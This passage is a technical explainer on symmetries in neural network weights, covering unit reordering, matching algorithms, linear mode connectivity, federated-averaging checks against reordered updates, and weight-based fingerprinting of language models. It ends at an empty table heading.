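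*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) both credit the observation to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who also asked whether any other changes to the weights preserve the function. According to Reed and Marks's textbook *Neural Smithing* (1999), Héctor Sussmann showed that if a network has one hidden layer of tanh units and none are redundant, the only other such change is to flip the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit. This works because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$. ReLU units allow rescaling instead of sign flips.

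### Counting the copies

A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ possible orders, and for a network with several hidden layers these numbers multiply. Since $512!$ is about $10^{1166}$, a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ copies. The digit-recognition network with two layers of 200 units has about $10^{750}$. Ainsworth and colleagues put the number for ResNet50 at $10^{55{,}109}$, compared with about $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. They also point out that only the random seed determines which copy training reaches.

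Reordering moves the numbers in a weight vector without changing them, so all these copies have the same magnitude. The magnitude of each weight matrix also stays the same. Permutation symmetry therefore affects comparisons of direction and distance between whole models, but not comparisons of magnitude.

The angle between two copies depends on the fraction of units that have moved. Suppose a network has one hidden layer whose units have equally long, mutually perpendicular weight vectors. If a fraction $f$ of the units change places, only the others contribute to the inner product, so the cosine falls to $1-f$. Moving a tenth of the units turns the vector by 26 degrees. A random reordering leaves an average of one unit in its old place, whatever the size of the layer, so in a large network the new vector is almost perpendicular to the old one.

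### Symmetries in transformers

We can reorder the hidden units in a transformer's feed-forward layers in the same way. Transformers also have attention layers, which consist of several parallel parts called heads. Each attention layer adds up its heads' outputs, so the order of the heads doesn't matter either.

We can also reorder a language model's embedding dimensions, which are the entries in the list of numbers that represents each token. Each layer reads this list and adds its result to it. *HuRef*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents a method for identifying the origin of language models and points out that we can reorder the entries if we rearrange the connected weights to match. Because all the layers share the list, they must all use the same order.

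Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, show that any rotation of the list works, not just a reordering, if the normalisation layers only divide the list by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. If these layers also have trainable scale factors, we can first multiply the factors into the next matrix without changing the function.

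Attention heads have a symmetry that doesn't involve reordering at all. A head turns each token into a query and a key, and the inner product of one token's query with another's key determines how much attention the first token pays to the second. Suppose the query is (1, 2) and the key is (3, 1), which gives a score of 5. Now multiply the query by an invertible matrix $M$ and the key by its inverse transpose $M^{-\top}$:

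$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (1,2)\,M=(1,3),\qquad (3,1)\,M^{-\top}=(2,1).$$

The score is still 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. The same cancellation works for every pair of tokens, so we can build $M$ into the head's query and key matrices. The value and output matrices, which determine what information the head passes on, allow a similar change with another invertible matrix $N$:

$$W_Q'=W_QM,\quad W_K'=W_KM^{-\top},\quad W_V'=W_VN,\quad W_O'=N^{-1}W_O.$$

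If $M$ and $N$ both equal minus the identity matrix, all four weight matrices change sign. The old and new attention weights then point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, but the head computes the same function. If the queries, keys and values have biases, these must change sign too.

These matrices can also vary continuously, so the equivalent weight vectors form surfaces instead of separate points. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) makes this point for rotations, which are one kind of invertible matrix. For a head with queries and values of length 64, $M$ and $N$ have 4,096 entries each. The weights of a model with 12 layers of 12 such heads can therefore move in about 1.2 million independent directions without changing the model's function.

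Li and Shen note that how a model encodes token positions can restrict these symmetries. Many language models use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. $M$ can then only rotate and scale each pair separately, because any other change would interfere with the position-dependent rotations. With queries of length 128, this reduces the number of free parameters in $M$ from 16,384 to 128. Rotary encoding doesn't restrict $N$, and it still allows the change of sign.

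### What a distance or an angle can show

A network's outputs change continuously with its weights, so two networks whose weight vectors are close enough will give similar outputs on any given input. How close they must be depends on the network.

A large distance or angle between two models' weights does not mean that they behave differently. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far an image model's query and key matrices are from their pretrained values. After ordinary fine-tuning to recognise scenes, the average distance was 0.3. Multiplying the fine-tuned matrices by random invertible matrices that cancel, as above, raised that distance to 270.3, about 900 times as much, without changing the model's function.

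### Why a common start keeps the units in order

Permutation symmetry would make every comparison of updates meaningless if units changed places during ordinary training. We can ignore it if the models started from the same weights, training moved each unit only a short distance compared with the distances between units, and nobody reordered the units afterwards.

Clients' models meet the first condition in every round of federated averaging, and so do models fine-tuned from the same published model. Two models trained from different random weights don't meet it, so the tenth unit in one has no particular relation to the tenth unit in the other.

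For the second condition, treat each unit as a vector containing its own input and output weights. Suppose the two closest units in a layer start a distance $D$ apart, and each client moves every unit by at most $r$. Two clients' versions of the same unit are then at most $2r$ apart, while their versions of different units are at least $D-2r$ apart. If

$$2r<D-2r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r<\frac D4,$$

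every unit is closer to its own counterpart than to any other unit. Perpendicular units of length 1 are $\sqrt2$ apart, so training can move each of them by up to 35% of its length before the order comes into doubt. Light fine-tuning usually moves the weights far less than this. Some units may start closer together and change places sooner, but mixing up two nearly identical units does little harm.

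Reed and Marks make the stronger claim that pure gradient descent never leaves the region of weight space it starts in, where each region corresponds to one order of the units. They argue that two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they can't cross. This holds if each unit has only one weight, because two points on a line must meet before they can change places. But real units have many weights, and even in a plane two points can go around each other, so symmetry alone can't keep the units in order during a long training run.

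*Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) constructs smooth paths between equivalent copies of a network. Along each path, the weights of two units become equal and then swap. The point where they are equal is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. Training would not necessarily follow such a path.

Experiments with averaging support the common-start argument, at least for simple networks. As described earlier, McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks worked only if they started from the same random weights. *Efficient Decentralized Deep Learning by Dynamic Model Averaging* (2018) tested intermediate cases by adding different amounts of noise to a common start. Averaging failed once the noise passed a critical level. Without noise, training converged even when the networks processed very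 many batches between averages. The paper attributes the failures to the distance between the weight vectors and doesn't test whether the units were ordered differently, so mismatched units are only one possible cause.

Some researchers think that units do change order during federated learning. *Fed2* (2021) argues that clients' units can end up in very different orders because the clients train separately, and *Federated Learning with Matched Averaging* (2020) argues that two networks are very likely to have their units in different orders. Both papers show that averaging would fail if the orders differed, but neither shows that a round of training from a common start is enough to make them differ.

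Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Position-Aware Neurons*, tried to measure how much misaligned units harm model averaging. They gave clients similar data and deliberately shuffled some of each client's units during local training. Each shuffle left the client's own function unchanged, but the averaged model became less accurate as more units were shuffled. On CIFAR-10, misplacing about 3.8% of each client's units lowered the averaged model's accuracy as much as giving the clients very different data.

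The 3.8% figure is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of units that move in practice. Training on different data also harms averaging in other ways, such as by teaching corresponding units different features. If those effects account for part of the lost accuracy, the true share is lower. The estimate also assumes that random shuffles do as much damage as any reordering that training causes.

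Li and colleagues then built networks in which the order of the units matters. They multiplied the output of unit $j$ in a layer of $J$ units by a fixed number,

$$1+A\sin(2\pi j/J),$$

so that a unit moved to another position would have a different effect. In one test with 16 clients, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 88.5%, and the typical gain was one or two percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from the fixed numbers making the clients' gradients more similar, rather than from keeping the units in place. Either way, the small gain suggests that accidental reordering is a minor problem in ordinary federated learning.

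### A client that reorders its units

The remaining condition, that nobody renumbers the units, depends on the clients. Suppose the server sends out the small network from the start of this section, and one client swaps its two hidden units and returns it. The client's model gives the right output for every input, so a server that tests it on examples will find nothing wrong. But the client's update is

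$$\theta'-\theta=(-1,1,1,-1,-4,4),$$

which has length 6. If the honest clients all increase the size of every weight by 10%, their update is $0.1\,\theta$, with a length of about 0.35. The reordering update is 17 times as long and has a cosine of −0.87 with the honest one. It fails both tests: FLTrust would give it a trust score of zero, and PoCQ would reject it for its length and for its direction.

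The length test also works for large networks. If randomly reordering the neurons makes the weight vector $w$ nearly perpendicular to its old direction, the update has length about $\sqrt2\,\lVert w\rVert$. When $w$ has length 100 and honest updates have length 1, the reordering update is about 141 times as long as an honest one. Reordering even one hidden layer changes the weight matrices before and after it, which is enough to fail PoCQ's length test.

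The direction test is less dependable. Let $r$ be the server's reference update, and suppose that $r$ is perpendicular to the reordered weights. The cosine between the reordering update and $r$ is then

$$-\frac{\cos(w,r)}{\sqrt2}.$$

The cosine is clearly negative if honest training mostly lengthens the weights, as in the small example. If $r$ is nearly perpendicular to $w$, the cosine is close to zero, so the update would pass PoCQ's threshold of −0.1, but FLTrust would give it almost no weight. If honest training mostly shortens the weights, for example because of strong weight decay, the cosine is positive and the reordering update appears to agree with the reference.

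Comparing a client's updates with its own past updates could fail completely. If the client applies the same reordering in every round, it sends nearly the same update each time, because the global weights change slowly. Successive updates then have a cosine close to 1, which a method such as KeTS treats as a sign of honesty.

The server is right to reject the reordered network, even though it works correctly on its own, because averaging it with the others damages the result. If one client in ten swaps the two units and the other nine return the network unchanged, the average is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 2.6, −0.6). The output for the input (1, 0) falls from 3 to 2.28, and the output for (0, 1) changes from −1 to −0.28. If all ten clients made the same swap, the average would be the swapped network, and its outputs would be correct. The damage comes from the mismatch between clients, so these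 tests are better understood as checks on whether an update is safe to average than on how a client's model behaves.

Research on model merging confirms that the damage can be severe in large networks. Merging combines the weights of models that different people have fine-tuned from the same base. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) presents PaRaMS, a method meant to let developers publish a model without others being able to merge it. PaRaMS reorders the feed-forward units to move the weights as far as possible from those of the base model, and rescales the attention matrices in ways that cancel out. The published model works as before.

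Tests of the full method on image classifiers covered 42 combinations of a protected and an unprotected model. The merged models' accuracy on the two original tasks was between 67% and 99.8% without protection and never exceeded 20% with it. In a separate test on a larger model, reordering alone reduced the average accuracy after merging to 5.9%. The full method also worked on the language model Llama 2, where it reduced accuracy at classifying emotions after merging from 97.6% to 21.4%.

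Anyone who has the base model can largely reverse this protection by looking for the order and scale that bring the protected weights closest to the base model's. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, this raised the merged model's accuracy from 7.1% to 80.3%, compared with 84.1% for a model without protection. The server in federated learning is in an even better position to do this, because it knows the exact weight vector it sent to the client.

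## Matching the units of two networks before comparing them

Unit matching can undo a deliberate reordering of a network's units. Researchers also use it on networks trained separately, starting from different random weights. This is harder because the units of the two networks may correspond only roughly, or not at all.

### The smallest angle over all orders

Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the weight vectors of networks A and B, and let $\pi(\theta_B)$ be B's weight vector after a reordering $\pi$ of its hidden units. The matched distance between the networks is the smallest value of $\lVert\theta_A-\pi(\theta_B)\rVert$ over all reorderings. Reordering doesn't change a vector's length, so the reordering that minimises the distance also maximises the inner product of $\theta_A$ and $\pi(\theta_B)$ and minimises the angle between them.

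Take the small network that computes $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. If we list each unit's input weights and then its output weight, its units are (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, −1). Suppose a second network has learned nearly the same function with the units (0.1, 0.9, −1.2) and (1.1, −0.1, 2.8). The inner products between the units are:

| | B's first unit | B's second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A's first unit | −3.5 | 9.5 |
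| A's second unit | 2.1 | −2.9 |

With the units in their original order, the two weight vectors have an inner product of −3.5 − 2.9 = −6.4, and the angle between them is 123 degrees. Swapping B's units raises the inner product to 9.5 + 2.1 = 11.6 and reduces the angle to less than 6 degrees.

To match the units of two networks with one hidden layer each, we choose one entry from each row and column of a table like this one so that the total is as large as possible. This is the linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly, even for thousands of units.

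### Weight matching, one layer at a time

In a deeper network, the order of a hidden layer affects the weight matrices on both sides of it, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. The weight matching algorithm that Ainsworth and colleagues introduced in Git Re-Basin handles the layers in turn:

1. Start with B's units in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer $\ell$ and hold the order of all the others fixed. For each pair of units, one from A and one from B, add the inner product of their incoming weights to the inner product of their outgoing weights. This gives the table of scores
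$$W_\ell^{A}P_{\ell-1}(W_\ell^{B})^{\top}+(W_{\ell+1}^{A})^{\top}P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^{B},$$
where $P_{\ell-1}$ and $P_{\ell+1}$ are the current orders of the neighbouring layers.
3. Solve the assignment problem for this table and reorder layer $\ell$ accordingly.
4. Do the same for the other hidden layers, in random order, and repeat until a full pass changes nothing.

The procedure always stops, because every change raises the total inner product and there are only finitely many orders of the units. But it can stop at an order that no change to a single layer improves, even though changing two layers together would.

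On one GPU, weight matching took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 33 seconds for ResNet50. In a few tests where the correct order of units was known, the algorithm recovered it exactly in three or four passes. These tests were the easiest case because a perfect match existed.

Repeating the passes makes a large difference. Ainsworth and colleagues averaged two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, which would each get roughly 76% of test images right. With weight matching beforehand, the averaged network got 51% right. OT-Fusion, an earlier method that goes through the layers once from input to output, gave 1.4%, and weight matching limited to a single pass gave about 7%. A single pass has to fix the order of each layer's units before the next layer's order is known, so it can't use the outgoing weights to tell apart two units with similar incoming weights.

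### Why the best match is hard to find

Ainsworth and colleagues used the quadratic assignment problem to prove that finding the best order is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. A fast method that always found the best order would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems for which none is known. In the quadratic assignment problem, a company has $d$ factories and $d$ sites, and wants factories with heavy traffic between them to be close together. If $C$ lists the traffic between factories and $D$ the distances between sites, the company needs the order $P$ that minimises $\langle PCP^{\top},D\rangle$.

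The weight matrix between two hidden layers leads to almost the same problem, except that its rows and columns can have different orders, $P$ and $Q$. To force the two orders to agree, the proof adds a large number $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $C$ and subtracts it from the diagonal of $D$. The inner product $\langle P(C+\lambda I)Q^{\top},\,D-\lambda I\rangle$ then contains the term

$$-\lambda^2\,\mathrm{tr}(PQ^{\top}),$$

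where the trace counts the positions at which $P$ and $Q$ agree. If $\lambda$ is large enough, this term outweighs all the others, so the minimum has $P=Q$. Everything that remains is constant except $\langle PCP^{\top},D\rangle$, so anyone who could solve the matching problem could also place the factories. (Matching maximises an inner product instead of minimising it, but changing the sign of one matrix converts one problem into the other.)

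The cosine found by weight matching is a lower bound on the highest cosine that any ordering of the units could give. If two networks are still far apart after matching, the algorithm may have missed a better ordering.

### Matching by activations

Activation matching pairs units that respond alike rather than units with similar weights. It runs both networks on the same examples and records each hidden layer's outputs in matrices $Z_A$ and $Z_B$, with one row per unit and one column per example. For each layer, it then finds the permutation matrix $P$ that reorders B's units to minimise $\lVert Z_A-PZ_B\rVert^2$. The order chosen for one layer doesn't affect the error in another, so each layer can be solved exactly as a separate assignment problem.

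Activation matching and weight matching can disagree. If two pixels always have the same brightness, a unit with input weights (1, 0) responds exactly like a unit with input weights (0, 1). Activation matching therefore treats the units as identical, but their input weights add nothing to the weight-matching score because they are perpendicular. However, activation matching needs example data, and the order it finds for the units doesn't necessarily minimise the angle between the two networks' weight vectors.

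Ainsworth and colleagues also tried a third method, which uses a training loop to adjust the order of the units so that the averaged network has a lower loss. This method produced the best averaged networks but took far more computation. Weight matching came surprisingly close without using any data.

### Chance agreement after matching

Matching raises the cosine even between unrelated networks, because it picks the best of an enormous number of ways to order the units. In the extreme case where each unit has only one weight, matching amounts to sorting both lists of weights. Two lists of 1,000 random numbers from the same bell curve, centered on zero, have a cosine close to zero in their original order and above 0.99 once both are sorted.

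Matching raises the cosine between unrelated networks even when each unit has many weights, though the increase is smaller. Suppose two random networks have 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 512 units and 10 outputs, and all their weights have the same spread. Each hidden unit has 794 incoming and outgoing weights, so the cosine between two units has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{794}$, or 0.035. Each unit in one network has 512 possible partners in the other, and the best of 512 random draws is on average about three standard deviations above zero. Matching therefore produces a cosine of about 0.1 between the whole networks. The formula for unmatched vectors gives a standard deviation of 0.0016 for this many weights, so a cosine of 0.1 would look like overwhelming evidence that the networks are related.

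For $n$ units with $m$ weights each, the matched cosine of two random networks is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n/m}$ when $n$ is very large, and somewhat less for layers of ordinary size. It shrinks as the whole network widens, because $m$ then grows much faster than $\ln n$. The right baseline for a matched cosine is the value the same matching algorithm gives for unrelated networks with the same architecture and weights of similar magnitude.

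### One basin after reordering

Most research on unit matching judges a match by averaging the two networks, not by the angle between them. The loss barrier between two weight vectors is the largest rise in loss on the straight line that joins them:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Bigl[\mathcal L\bigl(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\bigr)-\lambda\mathcal L(\theta_A)-(1-\lambda)\mathcal L(\theta_B)\Bigr].$$

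If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. In 2022, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that networks produced by ordinary training nearly always have no barrier between them once their units are suitably reordered. If so, these networks would all lie in a single basin of low loss after reordering, and the many separate basins in weight space would be reordered copies of it.

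Git Re-Basin provided the first strong evidence for this. On MNIST, all three matching methods removed the barrier between separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues connected two ResNet20 networks with no barrier, which nobody had done before for networks of this type, but they had to make the networks 32 times as wide as usual. At the normal width, a barrier remained after matching, and it shrank steadily as the networks got wider. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier between two ResNet50 networks of normal width by 67%.

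Matching also failed for networks early in training, for some networks trained with unsuitable learning rates, and for ConvNeXt, an image architecture with relatively few permutation symmetries. These failures don't refute the conjecture, since the algorithms might have missed a suitable order. A wide network has so many possible orders that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove.

Matching units does fail for some networks built by hand. Ainsworth and colleagues gave an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden layers of two units. The network has to output "yes" when $x_1$ is negative and $x_2$ is positive. Network A tests $x_2$ in its first layer and $x_1$ in its second, while network B tests them in the opposite order. Their outputs are identical for every input in this range. But their first-layer weights are exactly opposite, so averaging them in the original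 order gives zero, and the averaged network outputs "no" for every input. The other three possible orders also leave a barrier, because reordering units within a layer can't move a test from one layer to another.

The conjecture is therefore about training as much as architecture, because it holds only if ordinary training avoids such mismatched solutions. Nobody has fully explained why training would avoid them.

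### What matching brings into line

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured the distance between the two weight vectors and found that they stay far apart after matching, so closeness does not explain why the barrier vanishes. The last column below gives the cosine after matching, assuming the two vectors were equally long and perpendicular beforehand.

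| Network and images | Distance before matching | Distance after | Reduction | Loss barrier after | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Simple network, Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | −0.18 | 0.33 |
| Simple network, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | −0.03 | 0.36 |

Even after matching, the two ResNet20 networks would be about 82 degrees apart. Some of the remaining similarity could be due to chance, and measuring how much would require matching random pairs of the same size. Ito and colleagues also estimated the barrier by assuming the networks were close enough for a quadratic approximation of the loss to hold. For ResNet20 the estimate was 7.5, more than 40 times the actual barrier.

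Their explanation uses singular values. A matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions, called its singular vectors, and the singular values are the amounts by which it stretches along each one. Networks trained with different seeds had nearly the same singular values in their hidden layers but different singular vectors. Weight matching mainly aligned the singular vectors with large singular values, which have the most influence on a layer's output.

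Two matrices can share their strongest direction even when their cosine is very low. The squared length of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values. Suppose two matrices each have one singular value of 10 and 600 singular values of 1, so that each has a squared length of 700. If they agree completely on the strongest direction and are unrelated in the others, their inner product is about 100 and their cosine is only about 0.14. Both matrices still stretch an input along the strongest direction by a factor of ten, and so does their average.

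Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, reached a compatible result by looking at the networks' internal signals. Whenever two networks had no barrier between them, the signals in nearly every layer of the averaged network pointed in the same direction as the average of the two networks' signals. A short calculation shows when to expect this. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the signals that enter a layer in the two networks, and ignore the biases. If the averaged network receives the average of these signals, its layer computes

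$$\frac{W_A+W_B}{2}\cdot\frac{z_A+z_B}{2}=\frac{W_Az_A+W_Bz_B}{2}-\frac{(W_A-W_B)(z_A-z_B)}{4}.$$

If the last term is zero, the averaged layer gives exactly the average of the two layers' results. The activation function must also treat the average in a nearly linear way, which Zhou and colleagues checked separately. Weight matching makes $W_A-W_B$ smaller, and activation matching makes $z_A-z_B$ smaller. The product of these differences can also be zero when neither is small, if the weights differ only in directions in which the signals do not. This would explain how two networks 82 degrees apart can average well.

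### Pairs and larger groups

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes weak connectivity, in which each pair of networks may need its own reordering of units, from strong connectivity, in which reordering each network once connects it to all the others. Earlier experiments had matched only two networks at a time, which tests weak connectivity, so they couldn't establish that all trained networks share a single basin, which requires strong connectivity.

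They tested the difference with three networks, A, B and C. They matched A to C and B to C, then measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. If one basin contained all three, this barrier should have been as low as after matching A to B directly. It was much higher, although it fell as the networks got wider. Very wide networks may therefore have strong connectivity, but the evidence is weak. The matching method also matters. Ito and colleagues found that weight matching could connect three or more networks better than the method that trains the order to lower the loss of the average of two networks.

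A single reordering of units can match two networks throughout training. Sharma and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks, A and B, on CIFAR-10. They reordered B's units to match A's at the end of training, then applied the same reordering to B's earlier checkpoints. The error barrier between the two finished networks was around 70 percentage points without matching. With the reordering, it was 3 to 8 points between corresponding checkpoints throughout training. If $\pi$ is the reordering and B's weights move from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, then $\pi(\theta')-\pi(\theta)=\pi(\theta'-\theta)$, so the same reordering also puts B's updates in A's order. In principle, we can therefore compare the directions of updates from networks that started from different weights.

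Weight matching failed to align these networks before about epoch 80, even though the unit order found at the end of training aligned the same checkpoints. Weight matching depends on large weights, which appear late in training. Deleting the smallest weights before matching made no difference, while deleting weights at random made the match worse. Activation matching was generally more reliable, and the two methods did equally well only for wide, fully trained networks.

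### Very wide networks that need no matching

Both the conjecture and *Git Re-Basin* suggested that width helps because the units of a wider network can be ordered in more ways, which makes a good match more likely. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) challenged this explanation by averaging very wide networks without matching their units. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the averaged network lost, with standard deviations over three pairs of networks.

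| Network and images | Width | Accuracy barrier without matching | Accuracy barrier with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 16 × | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Simple network, Fashion-MNIST | 16 × | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 × | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 × | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 |

Matching gave a worse average in three of the four cases, but with only three pairs and such large standard deviations, this is poor evidence that matching does harm. More importantly, the unmatched barriers are small. The averaged networks stayed accurate even when Ito and colleagues shuffled the units at random before averaging.

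The averaged networks' loss initially stayed well above that of the original networks, even where accuracy had recovered, because the averaged networks gave the right answers with too little confidence. Ito and colleagues corrected this by multiplying all the outputs by one number, estimated on a fifth of the test images. On the remaining images, the loss barrier for ResNet-20 was 0.09 with this correction, compared with 0.17 after matching alone.

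The loss of confidence comes from a loss of length. If two vectors of length $r$ have a cosine of $c$, their average has length

$$r\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

The average of two perpendicular vectors of length $r$ has length $r/\sqrt2$, or 71% of the original. A cosine of 0.13, like the one implied for ResNet20 after matching, raises this only to 75%. The effect on the outputs depends on whether the two networks agree in the directions that carry the signal.

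In a deep network the outputs can shrink much faster than the weights. Take two networks with one input, two hidden layers of two units and one output. Network A sends its signal through the first unit of each hidden layer, and network B through the second. All the weights along each path are 1 and the rest are 0, so the weight vectors are perpendicular and both networks compute ReLU$(x)$. The averaged network has both paths, with weights of 0.5. Its weight vector is shorter by a factor of √2, but each path multiplies the signal by $0.5^3=0.125$, so the two paths together give an output of ReLU$(x)/4$. (Dividing A's own weights by √2 would have divided its output by only 2.8.)

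The averaged network halves each signal at every layer after the first, because only one of the two original networks has weights that act on that signal. In the formula for an averaged layer, the products $W_Az_B$ and $W_Bz_A$ are zero, which leaves a quarter of $W_Az_A+W_Bz_B$ instead of half. The first layer is an exception because both networks receive the same input. With $L$ layers of weights, the averaged network's output is therefore $2^{L-1}$ times smaller than the average of the two outputs.

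As in the ReLU networks described earlier, dividing all of a classifier's outputs by four lowers its confidence without changing the labels it predicts, and multiplying them by four restores its confidence. In ResNet and VGG networks, the normalisation layers undo much of the shrinkage before the output.

Real networks don't divide the units this neatly, but wide ones come close. Ito and colleagues found that most units in a very wide layer were barely active and that the active units of two networks seldom overlapped. If each network uses 50 of a layer's 1,000 units, chosen at random, they share only two or three on average. The averaged network then contains both originals side by side and behaves like an ensemble, which adds up the outputs of several networks. Shuffling the units makes no difference, because almost any order keeps the two sets of active units apart.

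Averaging networks without matching requires strong weight decay, which pushes unneeded weights toward zero. The main experiments on CIFAR-10 used a weight decay of 0.003. With 0.0001, the averaged VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks had large barriers again, and their signals no longer passed through separate units. Git Re-Basin may have needed matching because its CIFAR-10 networks used a weight decay of 0.0005 and a different kind of normalisation. The experiments without matching covered only small image classifiers, with layers far wider than usual.

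Another possible explanation is that wide networks tolerate any change of this size. Ito and colleagues tested this by moving a network in a random direction by the distance to another trained network. When the network was wide enough, the move barely affected accuracy or loss. A network at that distance can therefore be a slightly noisy copy of the original or one whose hidden units do quite different things. But tolerance to noise can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the shrinking outputs or the need to correct the confidence.

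A low barrier has at least two possible causes. Matched networks average well because their strongest directions agree, but very wide networks also average well without matching because their weights hardly interact. A low barrier alone is therefore poor evidence that two networks have corresponding units or a small angle between them.

### Giving each unit a fixed role

Matching would be unnecessary if every training run gave the same job to the same unit. Designers can try to arrange this by making the units of a layer different from the start, but Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, show that removing the exact symmetry may not be enough. They study networks that replace each weight matrix $W$ with

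$$W_{\text{eff}}=F+D\odot W,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $F$ and $D$ are fixed parts of the architecture and are the same in every run, while training changes only $W$. For example, $D$ can switch off a different set of connections for each unit, and $F$ can give the missing connections constant random values.

Suppose $D$ removes a unit's connection to one pixel. If a neighbouring pixel nearly always has the same brightness, the unit can use that one instead and loses little. Two units with different missing connections can then still learn each other's features. But if the neighbouring pixel carries the same signal at a tenth of the strength, the unit needs a weight ten times as large to respond equally. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training will tend to assign the feature to a unit connected to the stronger pixel. Bürgin and colleagues call neurons identifiable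 when differences of this kind lead separate runs to assign the same features to the same units.

The experiments used simple networks on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10. When $F$ was zero and only $D$ distinguished the units, averaging without matching failed about as badly as for ordinary networks, and activation matching helped about as much. The units still changed places between runs, even though the exact symmetry was gone. When the fixed values in $F$ were large, the simple networks averaged well without matching, and the ResNets did so to some degree. The units' original order then scored nearly as well as the best order activation matching could find, and far better than random orders.

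The training data also affect how much accuracy is lost when two networks are averaged. In one test, networks with 64 hidden units and large fixed weights were trained on artificial inputs that varied in 2, 8 or 32 dimensions. The averaged network was less accurate than the originals by 46.4, 15.7 and 6.1 percentage points respectively. In two dimensions, many of the 64 units respond almost identically to the data, so exchanging them has little effect. These figures come from only two pairs of networks per setting.

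Large fixed weights restrict the features that a unit can learn without very large trainable weights. They also distort the angle between networks, because the shared part $F$ raises the cosine between the full matrices $W_{\text{eff}}$ whatever the two networks have learned, just as shared normalisation weights do. We should therefore subtract $F$ before comparing the matrices.

### Comparing weight vectors within a layer

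Even a good match for a whole network ends in a single number. Min and Wang (2025), in *DOCS*, compare individual weight vectors instead, mainly to find out how similar the layers of a language model are to one another. Their index takes two weight matrices of the same size, with one column for each unit's weights, and works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine between every column of one matrix and every column of the other.
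2. For each column, keep the largest absolute cosine with any column of the other matrix.
3. Fit a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for the largest of many random values, to the results for each matrix, and take its peak as the typical best match.
4. Average the two peaks.

The order of the columns doesn't affect the result, so DOCS doesn't have to solve an assignment problem. It is looser than unit matching, because several units can share a best match and a vector matches its own negative perfectly. But DOCS does depend on the order of the entries within each column. Reordering one layer's units shuffles the entries of every weight vector in the next layer, so DOCS can't compare the deeper layers of two separately trained networks until the units in the preceding layers have been matched. This problem mostly disappears when comparing layers within one language model, because they all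 read from and write to the same embedding dimensions.

Min and Wang found that neighbouring layers of language models had more similar weights than distant ones. In one type of feed-forward matrix in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layers 7 to 12 formed a cluster, with similarity scores about twice those of other pairs of layers. CKA, the similarity score for internal signals, showed this structure less clearly when applied to the weights. CKA is unaffected by rotations, so it gives the same score to any two orthogonal matrices (those that only rotate or reflect their input), however different their columns are.

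Like unit matching, DOCS keeps the best of many cosines, so its scores need a baseline above zero. The feed-forward matrices of Llama 3.1 8B have 14,336 units with 4,096 input weights each. The cosine between random vectors with 4,096 entries has a standard deviation of 0.016, and the largest of 14,336 absolute cosines is typically about four times that, so unrelated matrices would score about 0.06. Min and Wang also compared base models from the Yi, Llama and Gemma families with their instruction-tuned versions, and every matrix scored above 0.7. Fine-tuning normally leaves the units in order, so the cosine between each vector and its own fine-tuned version would be a stricter test. DOCS takes the largest absolute cosine over all possible partners, so its value for each vector can only be equal or higher.

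## Using weights to tell whether one language model descends from another

Anyone can download an open-weight language model, fine-tune it and publish the result under a new name. If the licence restricts this reuse, the original developer may need to prove where the new model came from. Since light fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a model's weight vector, a small angle between two models' weight vectors should indicate a common origin, at least if nobody has tried to hide it.

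### Descendants keep their direction

Zeng and colleagues tested this idea with HuRef, the fingerprinting method mentioned earlier. They compared LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, with ten models that other groups had made from it and with four models of the same architecture trained from scratch. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Origin | Cosine with LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
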